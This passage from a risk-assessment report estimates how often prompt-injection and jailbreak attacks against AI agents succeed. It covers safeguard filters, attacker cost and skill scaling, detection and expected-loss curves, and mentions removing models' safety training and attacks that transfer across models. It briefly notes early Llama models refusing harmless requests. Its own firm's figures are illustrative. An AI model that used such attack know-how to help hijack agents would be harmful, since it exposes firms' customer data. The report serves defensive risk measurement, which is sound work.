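The attackers in the next table had practised on the scenarios or on earlier models. "Tries" is the share of all tries that succeeded, and "scenarios" is the share of scenarios in which at least one try succeeded. The safeguards are filters that inspect what the agent reads. In the browser tests, they also include a filter that blocks dangerous tool calls. The Opus 4.6 figures are from Anthropic's February 2026 card, as reported by VentureBeat. All the models reason before acting.

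| Model and card | Surface | Tries per scenario | Tries, no safeguards | Scenarios, no safeguards | Tries, with safeguards | Scenarios, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface | 200 | 17.8% | 78.6% | – | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, July | Graphical interface | 200 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8, July | Coding | 200 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
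| Opus 4.8, July | Browser | 10 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Opus 5, July | Graphical interface | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 5, July | Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Opus 5, July | Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5, September | Coding | 200 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Opus 5, September | Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
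| Fable 5.1, September | Graphical interface | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Fable 5.1, September | Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, September | Browser | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The success rate of attacks on Opus 4.6 depended heavily on the surface attacked. With a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. VentureBeat reports that the same kind of attack failed on all 200 tries in a constrained coding environment, even without safeguards.

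Some differences in the table are too small to mean anything, because with only 14 scenarios, one more broken scenario raises the rate by seven percentage points. Opus 4.8's rise from seven broken scenarios to eight after Anthropic turned the filters on is almost certainly chance. Opus 4.6's fall from 78.6% to 57.1% would correspond to a drop from 11 broken scenarios to 8, so it is not firm evidence that the safeguards worked.

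Opus 5's coding results differ between July and September partly because the tested system had changed. In September, a classifier could pass a request to the older Opus 4.8, which gave 57% of the valid answers in that test. Gray Swan also found that July's runs labelled "without thinking" had reasoning switched on, so the table omits them.

A filter's value depends on how many tries the attacker makes. In the coding row for the stronger attacker, the filter reduced the share of successful tries against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, yet the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios, because 200 tries are far more than enough at 18% per try. If every scenario were equally hard and the tries were independent, the same filter would cut the chance of success for an attacker who makes three tries from nearly 100% to about 45%.

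The browser results look much better. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, though this was only with the strongest safeguards on and ten tries per scenario. *The Decoder* ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but zero successes in 129 scenarios still leaves an upper bound of about 2.3% on the share of scenarios where an attack would succeed. According to the September card, the attackers in that round's browser test developed their attacks against Opus 4.7 and then reused them on newer models, so nobody had tried to get around the new safeguards specifically.

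Anthropic's page on browser defences reports a 1.4% attack success rate for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, against an adaptive attacker given 100 attempts per environment. That figure is the share of all attacks the model encountered that succeeded. The share of environments where at least one attempt succeeded could be much higher.

### From tries to dollars

As in Lenin's formula for repeated attempts, an attacker who pays c dollars per try, with probability p of success, spends an average of c/p per success. If each try costs $10 (an illustrative figure that covers model use, sending accounts and some of the attacker's time) and has a 4.7% chance of success, the average is about $210 per success. When tries are independent, this average is the same whether the attacker gives up after one try or after 100, because giving up early reduces expected spending and expected successes by the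 same proportion.

When targets differ in difficulty, it becomes expensive for an attacker to keep trying the same one. The table uses the two-group model that fits Opus 4.5 and treats each scenario as a different firm. It assumes that the attacker stops at the first success and cannot tell in advance which firms are breakable.

| Gives up after | Chance of success | Average tries used | Tries per success | Cost per success at $10 a try |
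|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 try | 4.7% | 1 | 21 | $210 |
| 10 tries | 34% | 8 | 24 | $240 |
| 30 tries | 57% | 19 | 33 | $330 |
| 100 tries | 63% | 45 | 72 | $720 |

An attacker who wants records from any firm does best to make a few tries at each and move on. An attacker who wants a particular firm's records has to pay the higher price, most of which goes on tries against firms where the attack will never succeed. The cost of developing the attack is extra.

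In this model, each failed try lowers the chance that the next one works, from 4.7% at the start to 3.3% after ten failures, 1.1% after 30 and 0.25% after 50. If success is worth $5,000, another $10 try is worthwhile only while its chance of success exceeds 0.2%, so a rational attacker stops after about 53 failures. Under the independence formula, the chance stays at 4.7%, so the same attacker would keep trying no matter how many tries had failed.

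Few published studies measure success against money directly. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, July 2026) does so for AI agents that solve hacking challenges. The researchers capped spending at $2.10 per attempt in most runs, then replayed the records to see what each agent would have solved under a cap of $0.80. With the larger budget, GPT-5.5's success rate rose only 2.6 percentage points, because it solved most challenges cheaply. Claude Opus 4.8's rose 18.8 points, from 55.6% to 74.4%.

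The success rate of DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model with public weights, rose from 76.1% to 86.4%. The average cost per solved challenge rose only from $1.03 to $1.45, but the additional solves cost much more than that. The larger cap added $18.45 to the bill and about four solved challenges, or roughly $4.60 each, which is four and a half times the average under the smaller cap. (The published costs per solve appear to divide the bill for three runs at every challenge by the number solved in an average run. If so, all these dollar figures are about three times the cost of one successful run, though their ratios still hold.) An attacker deciding whether to continue should compare the gain with the cost of the next success, and so should a firm that wants to predict when attackers will stop.

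The study also shows that a refusal by one model may add little to an attacker's costs. Claude Fable 5 refused every hacking challenge, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 attempts. But DeepSeek v4 Flash refused none and solved challenges at $1.45 each, compared with $1.16 for GPT-5.5, which had the highest success rate. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, Sol's success rate rose from 9.4% to 87.2%, although other things may have changed between the two runs.

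Spending more does not always raise success by much. Kassianik and colleagues also had agents investigate a recorded break-in from its security logs. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The researchers attributed success on this task more to well-chosen searches than to the number of searches. Neither task is prompt injection, so the firm can borrow the method of recording spending on every try and plotting success against a cap, but it cannot borrow the dollar values.

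### Detection as a limit on tries

For an attack on a live agent, getting caught may end a campaign long before the money runs out. Suppose that after each failed try there is a probability d that the firm notices and shuts the attacker out for good. The chance of success with an unlimited budget is then

p / [1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)].

In the two-group model, with p at 7.5% for breakable targets, an attacker who is never detected succeeds against 63% of targets. That falls to 39% if d is 5%, 28% if d is 10%, and 9% if d is 50%. Even a detector that catches only one failed attack in ten would more than halve a persistent attacker's success rate, but it would not stop an attacker whose first email works.

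The result depends on detection stopping the attacker for good. If the firm only blocks an address, the attacker can open another, so detection raises the cost of each try without limiting the number of tries. With new accounts at $5 each and a 10% chance of a block after each failure, an account lasts ten failed tries on average, which adds about $0.50 to the cost of each try. To limit the number of tries, the firm has to recognise the attack when it comes from a new sender, or change the defence once it has seen an attempt.

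Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues argue that limiting tries protects strong models considerably but weak ones hardly at all. Their results for nearly complete answers support this. Allowing ten tries instead of 100 would have reduced success against gpt-oss 120B from 90% to 40%, but would not have reduced it against Qwen3 8B. For fully harmful answers, however, the same limit would have helped even with the weaker models, reducing success from 90% to 36% for Llama 3.1 and from 94% to 62% for Qwen3. The value of limiting tries therefore depends partly on how severe an outcome the firm is trying to prevent.

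A limit on live tries also does little against attackers who practice on another model first, because their attacks can carry over. The researchers took the 40 most harmful attacks they found against gpt-oss 120B and sent them unchanged to commercial models. The attacks succeeded 70% of the time against GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only 17.5% against Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% against Claude Sonnet 4.6.

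The small firm could apply this by limiting how many emails its support agent reads from an unknown sender. Suppose it tested 40 campaigns by medium attackers, and three had succeeded by the first email, nine by the fifth and 12 by the fifteenth. These figures are illustrative, like the rest of the firm's, and 12 in 40 matches the 0.30 in its attack tree. A limit of five emails would reduce the chance of a hijack by email from 0.30 to 9 in 40, or 0.225. If the firm had recorded only the result after 15 emails and worked backwards with the independence formula, it would have expected the same limit to reduce the chance to 0.11.

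The formula also overstates how much the limit reduces the risk of a leak. Without outbound controls, the limit lowers the medium attacker's chance of getting the records out from 0.344 to 0.290, but the formula gives 0.208. This is because the formula spreads the successes evenly over all 15 emails, when most of them came early. The firm can avoid the error at no extra cost by having testers record which email worked.

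## Measuring how success grows with attacker skill

Curves that plot success against tries or money show how one kind of attacker does as it tries more times or spends more. To measure the effect of skill, a tester has to hold the number of tries fixed and compare attackers of different skill. That requires a scale for skill, but skill at attacking AI agents has no natural unit.

One way round this is to use automated attackers. These are language models, so their scores on a general exam can stand in for their skill. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tried this for jailbreaks with more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models.

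### The capability gap

The study used 22 attacking models and 29 targets. Models with safety training usually refuse to help with an attack, so the researchers first removed the attackers' safety training by training them further on about 1,500 harmful examples. This changed their exam scores by at most four percentage points. The attackers then tried to make the targets comply with 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public dataset.

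They used four published methods. PAIR and TAP rewrite a request based on the target's replies, PAP applies a list of persuasion techniques, and Crescendo builds up to the request over several messages. Each method had up to 25 tries per request and counted as successful if any try worked. For each pair of models, the researchers kept only the best method's result, so their rates describe an attacker who already knows which method works best on the target.

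An attacker's success rate, averaged over all targets, rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of subjects from physics to law. Against any one target, the rate followed an S-curve. It stayed low while the attacker was much weaker than the target, rose steeply when the two were close in strength, and levelled off near the top.

The formula for the S-curve uses log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. An exam score of 0.80, for example, has odds of 4 and log-odds of 1.39. The capability gap is the log-odds of the attacker's score minus the log-odds of the target's score. For the median target,

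log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

If the two models have equal scores, the gap is zero and the log-odds of success are −0.79, a probability of 31%. If the attacker scores 0.62 and the target 0.80, the gap is 0.49 − 1.39 = −0.90, and the probability is 9%. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 68%. The table gives the formula's predictions for success within 25 tries.

| Attacker's score | Target scores 0.62 | Target scores 0.80 | Target scores 0.90 |
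|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 9% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 0.62 | 31% | 9% | 2% |
| 0.80 | 68% | 31% | 10% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 65% | 31% |

The curve has the same form as the item response models that some attack-tree researchers borrowed from educational testing, except that the target's exam score replaces the question's difficulty.

Some evidence suggests that the curve can predict results as well as describe them. A curve the researchers fitted to targets from the Qwen2.5 family closely matched the results against commercial reasoning models, which they had left out of the fit. However, the commercial models all outscored every attacker, so this tested only the lower part of the curve.

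### What an exam score misses

The formula uses one exam score to represent both the attacker's skill and the target's resistance. Four early Llama models were far more robust than their scores predicted, and the researchers left them out of the median curve. The researchers suspect that unusually heavy safety training made these models more robust, since the Llama 2 models sometimes refused harmless requests too. Later Llama models fit the general trend.

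Exam scores are also an imperfect measure of attacking skill. An attacker's success correlated more strongly with its results in subjects such as psychology than in science and mathematics, perhaps because persuasion matters. Specialised training can also improve an attacker without making it better at exams. Gray Swan trained its attacker for longer, which raised its success rate per try against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93%. On the formula's scale, that gain is equivalent to raising an exam score from 0.62 to 0.98, though the comparison is loose because Gray Swan counted single tries.

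The constants in the formula depend on the attack methods and the harmful requests. Better methods moved the curve towards weaker attackers and made it steeper. Every attacker did better on a second set of requests, but the curves kept their S-shape.

The formula is least reliable for very large gaps. At a gap of −3.5 it predicts a success rate of 0.1%, which is too low to measure with 50 requests, and Panfilov and colleagues report only that success did not exceed 20% beyond that point. Small errors in an attacker's score also matter a good deal near the top of the exam, where a rise from 0.90 to 0.92 increases the predicted odds of success by half.

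The study covered only jailbreaks. Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 4 Argon showed that attacker skill also matters for indirect prompt injection. The target's capability is a less consistent predictor of robustness to these attacks, since CAISI found that more capable models were not always more robust.

The small firm can therefore use the same shape of curve but should fit its own constants. Suppose it runs three attacking models against the copy of its support agent, using the same method and 40 campaigns for each. Models that score 0.40, 0.62 and 0.80 on the exam succeed in 4, 9 and 18 campaigns (illustrative figures). A straight line fitted to the log-odds of success against the log-odds of the exam score has a slope of about 1.1. It predicts that an attacker scoring 0.90 would succeed in about two thirds of campaigns. The prediction is rough because there are so few campaigns, but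 the firm can check it when a stronger model comes out.

### Human and automated attackers

Panfilov and colleagues also used their curve to forecast how often human testers will succeed as models improve. They assumed that human testers attack as skilfully as a model with an exam score of 0.898 and that their skill stays constant. Under these assumptions, a human tester would succeed on 64% of requests against a target that scores 0.80, 31% against one that scores 0.898 and 11% against one that scores 0.95.

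Results from human contests neither confirm nor refute this forecast. People succeeded in roughly 3.4% of attempts in the 2025 contest reported in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, and in 3.2% in the 2026 contest, which had 464 participants. These similar rates do not show that human attackers have kept their edge, because the contests used different tasks and the 2026 contest also required concealment. Attacks could have become easier or harder between the two. Every attempt in the public email challenge failed, which seems to favour the forecast, but few participants were persistent. A proper test would have the same people attack successive models under the same rules.

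A fixed exam score is an odd way to describe a person because, as the researchers acknowledge, people keep learning and reuse tricks that worked on earlier requests. People found several methods that automated attacks did not, such as spreading a request over several messages, and these later worked against many models. Automated attackers with full access to a model, however, find effective strings of text that look like nonsense and that a person would be unlikely to try.

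Placing human testers on the scale by their results is more useful. If a tester succeeds on half of the requests against a target that scores 0.80, solving the formula for the attacker's score gives about 0.86. The tester counts as equal in attacking skill to a model with that score, whether or not they could pass the exam. The firm can do the same with its own fitted curve, provided people and models attack the same scenarios with the same number of tries.

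This comparison should use individuals' results. In the 2025 contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, the contestants as a group easily beat the automated search, but the best individual beat it only slightly. A lone medium attacker is more like one contestant than like 500, while a well-funded group can hire several people with different ideas.

### Buying skill

The forecast for human testers also assumes that they work without help. In practice, people can rent or download a better attacker than themselves.

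*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) examines how little it can cost to improve an attacking agent. The researchers started with an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a model with public weights, and looked for ways to improve its hacking without help from people or stronger models. An attacker can give the agent more attempts, allow more steps in each attempt, have it rewrite its instructions after a failure, retrain the model on its own successful attempts, or have the agent redesign its way of working. With eight hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, the researchers raised the agent's success rate on a set of hacking challenges by more than 40%. This is a relative increase, so a 40% gain would take an agent from solving half of the challenges to solving 70%. If the chip rents for $3 an hour (an illustrative price), the improvement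 costs $24.

The test set contained only 36 challenges, all from a competition for high-school students, so the gain may not be the same size on harder work. According to the study, hacking suits self-improvement because the attacker can usually tell at once whether an attempt has worked. The usefulness of self-improvement also depends on whether the attacker can reset the target. Someone who works on a downloaded program can restart it and try again. A live system may lock an account or block an address after a failure, so the attacker has to improve beforehand and then do as much as possible in one attempt.

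The firm's live support agent is a target of the second kind, but an attacker's own copy of it can be reset at will and shows which tools the agent called. A medium attacker would therefore spend most of the money on practice. Panfilov and colleagues also gave two fixed attackers different models to judge which of their attempts had come closest to success. A better judge did not help over 25 tries, but it raised the success rate of the single attempt that the judge ranked highest. This suggests that an attacker who can practise but dares to send only one email would gain from spending some of the money on a better judge.

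More computing also increases skill directly. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports tests by Lyptus Research that rate a model by how long a human would need to do the hacking tasks it can complete. GPT-5.3 Codex completed tasks of about 3.1 hours when limited to two million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and 10.5 hours with ten million. Since 2024, the length of the tasks that the best models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months.

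Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) give the most concrete price for expert work in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. They gave GLM-5.3, a model with public weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. For all six Firefox versions they tested, the model worked out the underlying flaws and built a web page that could steal a file from anyone who visited it, at a cost of about $1,000 per version. Such work used to require considerable expertise, and $1,000 is the spending limit for the firm's low attacker.

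That price excludes preparation. The researchers spent over $100,000 on Firefox, including the test environment and early trials, and about the same amount on Chrome, where they did not succeed. The first attacker to develop such a method would need more than a medium budget, but anyone who obtained the finished set-up could repeat the attack for $1,000. Neither attack involved prompt injection, so the firm can learn from them only how cheap expert work has become.

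Attackers prefer models with public weights because they can remove the safety training and no company can cut off their access. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that these models trail the best closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months since January 2026. The general figure may be the better guide to prompt injection, which depends more on language and persuasion than on knowledge of software flaws.

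Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could in April 2026. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells a competing product, but Ament and colleagues met no refusals in their Firefox work. GLM-5.3 may be less capable than Mythos Preview, since Epoch AI's figure for the lag between open and closed models would put it level with closed models from before Mythos Preview.

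Open models can also be much cheaper to use. AISI paired models and compared their costs on tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later and performed about as well overall, cost $0.28. These were probably the easier tasks, and the costs are based on advertised prices.

### How soon an estimate goes out of date

When AI gets cheaper, an attacker's budget buys more skill. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of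 5- to 10-fold a year.

The firm can use these rates to work out when its estimate for a medium attacker will be out of date. Its illustrative estimate is a 0.30 chance that such an attacker hijacks the agent by email. If that came from 40 test campaigns, the 95% confidence interval runs up to about 0.45. The firm could reasonably treat the estimate as out of date once the true chance has probably risen past 0.45.

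For a high attacker, the firm's figure is 0.60. Suppose that the whole difference between the two levels comes from AI work that costs $1 million today, which a medium attacker with $10,000 cannot afford. Once the price has fallen a hundredfold, the medium attacker can buy the same work, and the chance of a hijack is 0.60 for both. At 13-fold a year this takes

ln 100 / ln 13 = 1.8 years,

or about 22 months. If the log-odds of success rise steadily over that period, they pass the value for 0.45 about halfway, after 11 months. The next table repeats the calculation for the other rates.

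| Fall in price per year | $1 million of AI work costs $10,000 after | Medium attacker's chance passes 0.45 after |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7-fold | 36 months | 18 months |
| 5-fold | 34 months | 18 months |
| 10-fold | 24 months | 12 months |
| 13-fold | 22 months | 11 months |
| 75-fold | 13 months | 7 months |

The calculation probably overstates how fast attackers improve in one respect, because part of a criminal group's budget pays for people and sending accounts, which do not get cheaper at these rates. It also assumes that the price of attack work falls as the price of answering exam questions does.

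But it leaves out sudden improvements. A medium attacker may be unable to get help from the best closed models at any price, because the models refuse or the developer closes the account. When a company publishes the weights of a comparable model, that attacker gains the ability immediately. According to AISI's figures, this happens four to seven months after the closed model appears. AISI warns that the past lag does not show whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

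How long an estimate stays valid therefore depends on which attacker the firm tested with. If it used the best model with public weights, the next release could make the estimate too low within weeks. If it used an attacker as good as the best closed model, the estimate will probably overstate the risk from medium attackers until they catch up, which will take roughly four to seven months. The firm should test its medium level with a stronger attacker than medium attackers have today, record the date and the model used, and repeat the test within six months. It has reason to test sooner if a much stronger open model is released or someone publishes an attack on the kind of agent it uses.

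Low risk estimates can become outdated faster than high ones as attackers improve. If medium attackers reached the present high level in every part of the firm's attack tree, their chance of leaking records without outbound controls would roughly double, from 0.344 to 0.745. With the controls, it would rise almost sixfold, from 0.059 to 0.334. The controls would still prevent more than half of the leaks, but a firm that had stopped testing because 0.059 looked safe would be greatly underestimating its risk.

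The firm can slow this down by upgrading its own agent, because success depends on the gap between the two models. Under Panfilov and colleagues' formula, the chance of a successful jailbreak rises from 9% to 65% if the attacker improves from a score of 0.62 to 0.90 while the agent stays at 0.80. If the agent improves at the same pace in log-odds, the chance stays at 9%. But the attacker can switch to a new model the day it comes out, while the firm first has to check that the new model still does the job and resists hijacking at least as well as the old one.

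## Turning success rates into a curve of expected loss

The attack tree gives the chance that one campaign leaks customer records. To calculate an expected annual loss, the firm also has to estimate how many campaigns it will face in a year and what a leak would cost. Companies already make such estimates for ordinary cyber risk. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a well-established framework, combines how often losses occur with how much they cost. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) explains that FAIR derives the frequency of losses from how often threats occur and how susceptible the organisation is to them.

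### Expected annual loss at each level

The firm's estimates below are all illustrative. Its attack tree gives the chances of a leak with and without the outbound controls.

| | Low | Medium | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns per year | 20 | 2 | 0.1 | |
| Loss per leak | $50,000 | $200,000 | $2 million | |
| Chance of a leak per campaign, no controls | 0.071 | 0.344 | 0.745 | |
| Leaks per year, no controls | 1.42 | 0.69 | 0.074 | 2.18 |
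| **Expected annual loss, no controls** | **$71,000** | **$138,000** | **$149,000** | **$357,000** |
| Chance of a leak per campaign, with controls | 0.005 | 0.059 | 0.334 | |
| Leaks per year, with controls | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.033 | 0.24 |
| **Expected annual loss, with controls** | **$5,000** | **$23,000** | **$67,000** | **$95,000** |

Without controls, the expected annual loss from medium attackers is 2 × 0.344 × $200,000, or about $138,000. The table rounds its entries only after the calculation. The controls save the firm about $262,000 a year. They are proportionally less effective against high attackers than against low ones, but they save more ($82,000 versus $66,000) because each leak to a criminal group costs much more.

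The controls also raise High attackers' share of the expected loss from 42% to 70%. The firm expects only one campaign from these attackers in ten years, and it knows less about them than about any others.

The loss per leak depends on the firm more than on the model. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied how to price insurance against agents' costly mistakes. Among its simulated customers, a single price per product overcharged those with little at stake by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and undercharged financial firms by up to $55,000. The paper concerns errors more than attacks, but the same reasoning applies to a leak. The small firm should base its estimate of the loss on its own contracts, customers and legal duties, because an average over all firms that use the same model could be far off.

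### Where the frequencies come from

Attack frequency is harder to estimate. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) notes that traditional databases of software flaws do not track how often AI systems fail. Insurers cannot fill the gap yet because, as Xu and colleagues point out, there is no history of settled claims for AI agents. For cyber incidents in general, Cyentia Institute's *2025 Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which analyses public loss records from 2008 to 2024, warns that industry-wide averages can misstate the exposure of many organisations.

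The firm can count some low-level campaigns in its own mail logs, though it will miss those that nobody noticed. It cannot do this for high-level campaigns. If they occurred 0.1 times a year on average, the firm would have a 74% chance of seeing none in three years. At 0.5 a year, it would still have a 22% chance. Three years without one are therefore only weak evidence that the rate is low.

Past counts may also underestimate the number of attacks in the coming year. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents. Once such a tool is on sale, many more people can run a medium-level campaign.

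With so little data, the firm has to ask people who know something about attackers, using a method that limits their biases. The most detailed example for AI and cyber risk is by Murray and colleagues, whose core team is mostly from SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risk.

### The SaferAI study

The study asks how much more damage cyber attackers can do when they use AI. Its nine scenarios use RAND's OC levels to describe the attackers:

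- OC1: phishing that redirects invoice payments
- OC2: data theft with purchased passwords, and the theft of passwords for resale
- OC3: attacks that overload a service, and ransomware against small and large companies
- OC4: sabotage of small and large infrastructure
- OC5: espionage by a leading state

Risk in each scenario is the product of the study's four factors: number of actors, attempts per actor, chance of success and damage per success. The researchers split the chance of success into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving between machines. They asked for the probability of each step given that the previous one had succeeded, so they didn't have to assume that the steps were independent.

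They decided against attack trees because a tree for one network would not represent a whole class of targets and would need too many estimates. Neither problem applies to the small firm, because it has only one system to model.

In the ransomware scenario for small companies, the researchers estimated the frequency of attacks without direct data. They started from about 700 groups that rent ransomware from its developers and guessed that 200 of these were ten-person gangs. They estimated that 40% of the gangs target companies of the right size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the remainder break in through a software flaw. This left about ten gangs. They then calculated a gang's attempts per year in three ways, getting 150 from working hours, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the income a gang needs. They settled on 200, giving most weight to the working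 hours.

The steps multiply to a 6.4% chance of success. Damage per success is about $0.8 million, of which only $165,000 is the average ransom and the rest is the cost of recovery. The baseline, without AI, is therefore

10 actors × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

across all victims. As a check, the researchers worked out that each gang member would take in about $210,000 a year before costs, which they found plausible. But the plausible range is 1 to 40 for actors and 75 to 500 for attempts. Those two ranges alone allow anything from 75 to 20,000 attacks a year.

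To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers ran a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part. For each factor, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. The experts imagined attackers with AI systems at five increasing levels of ability, each defined by the hardest task the system could solve on one of two hacking benchmarks. With ten factors, each expert had to make 50 estimates per round.

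That was too much work to repeat for every scenario, so the nine experts covered only the small-company ransomware scenario. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five different specialists. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of actors were up to 70% lower, and their predicted increase in total risk was in some cases less than a tenth of the human experts'. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

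The researchers then combined the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which. In this network, the AI system's benchmark score influences each of the other factors. They calculated the total by Monte Carlo sampling. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. Using one expert per draw matters because someone who expects many attackers may also expect them to succeed often, and mixing experts within a draw would lose that link.

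AI available in late 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for OC1 phishing. The increase did not vary consistently with attacker level, so the study supports neither the common view that AI mainly helps amateurs nor the opposite view. None of the four factors was consistently the main cause of the increase, and the number of attempts was never the main cause.

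Estimated risk fell for OC5 espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of the time would hinder or mislead skilled attackers. The researchers also found that these experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average of a skewed quantity even if nothing else changes, so at least part of the fall is an artefact of the method. The results also describe AI that is more than a year old. If hacking ability has kept doubling every 5.7 months, the rate Lyptus Research measured, it has doubled more than twice since then.

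The study models attackers who use AI against ordinary companies, not attackers who target an AI agent, so the firm cannot reuse the study's dollar values, step probabilities or increases in risk. It can use the study's method to estimate the two inputs that it cannot test. For example, it could ask a security contractor, an insurance broker and its own operations manager for separate ranges, have them compare reasons, and ask again. It can estimate the chance of success better by attacking a copy of its own agent than by asking for opinions.

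### The chance of a large loss

With outbound controls, the firm's expected loss is $95,000 a year, but it will almost never lose close to that amount in any one year. In most years it will lose nothing, occasionally it will lose $50,000 or $200,000, and very rarely it will lose $2 million. A loss-exceedance curve shows this spread by giving, for each amount, the chance that a year's losses exceed it.

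If leaks at each level occur independently at a steady average rate of r per year, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − e⁻ʳ. For attackers at the high level, with no controls in place, r is 0.074 and the chance is 7.2%. Combining the three levels gives these points on the curve, which are illustrative, like the inputs.

| Losses in a year exceed | No controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
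| $0 | 89% | 22% |
| $100,000 | 61% | 14% |
| $250,000 | 35% | 4.0% |
| $500,000 | 12% | 3.3% |
| $1 million | 7.2% | 3.3% |

Without controls, losses stay below the $357,000 average in 77% of years, so a manager who judged the risk from a few typical years would underestimate it. The table also shows that the controls work much better against moderate losses than against the largest ones. They cut the chance of losing more than $250,000 to about a ninth of its level without them, but the chance of losing more than $1 million only to a little under half.

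The average loss in the worst 5% of years, which insurers call CVaR95, is one measure of large losses. The controls reduce the firm's CVaR95 by only 39%, from about $2.4 million to about $1.5 million, compared with a 73% reduction in expected loss. A firm that could not survive a $2 million loss should give more weight to the reduction in CVaR95.

The real curve probably extends to larger losses, because leaks to the same kind of attacker vary in cost. If nine in ten leaks to a criminal group cost $1 million and the tenth costs $11 million, the average is still $2 million and the expected annual loss does not change. But the firm has a 0.7% chance each year of losing more than $10 million without controls, and a 0.3% chance with them. Actual cyber losses are about this uneven. According to *150,000 Incidents Prove Time Is the Variable That Matters*, a summary of the Cyentia Institute study,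 the median incident cost $2.9 million and the 95th percentile was $32 million, eleven times as much. These amounts come from publicly recorded incidents, so they are a poor guide to what a small firm would lose.

Insurance can cover a rare large loss, but the insurer then faces the same kind of loss on a larger scale. Xu and colleagues show that adding more customers does not remove the risk when a shared cause, such as a faulty model update, can hit them all at once. An attack built for a popular support agent would have the same effect. Their pricing formula therefore adds a charge for CVaR95 to the expected loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that a system which withstands sustained attack without leaking data has much smaller tail risk, so a firm with good test results could reasonably ask for a lower premium.

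### Which input matters most

Every input so far has been a single number, but the firm knows each only within a range. A sensitivity check moves one input at a time from the bottom of its range to the top and recalculates the total. The table shows the results for the agent with outbound controls, starting from a total of $95,000. The ranges are illustrative. For the chance of a leak, the top of each range is the upper limit the firm calculated earlier for steps that may depend on each other.

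| Input | Estimate | Range | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: campaigns per year | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.5 | $42,000 to $363,000 |
| High: average loss per leak | $2 million | $0.5 to $6 million | $45,000 to $229,000 |
| Medium: campaigns per year | 2 | 0.5 to 8 | $77,000 to $166,000 |
| High: chance of a leak | 0.334 | 0.15 to 0.50 | $58,000 to $128,000 |
| Medium: average loss per leak | $200,000 | $50,000 to $600,000 | $77,000 to $142,000 |
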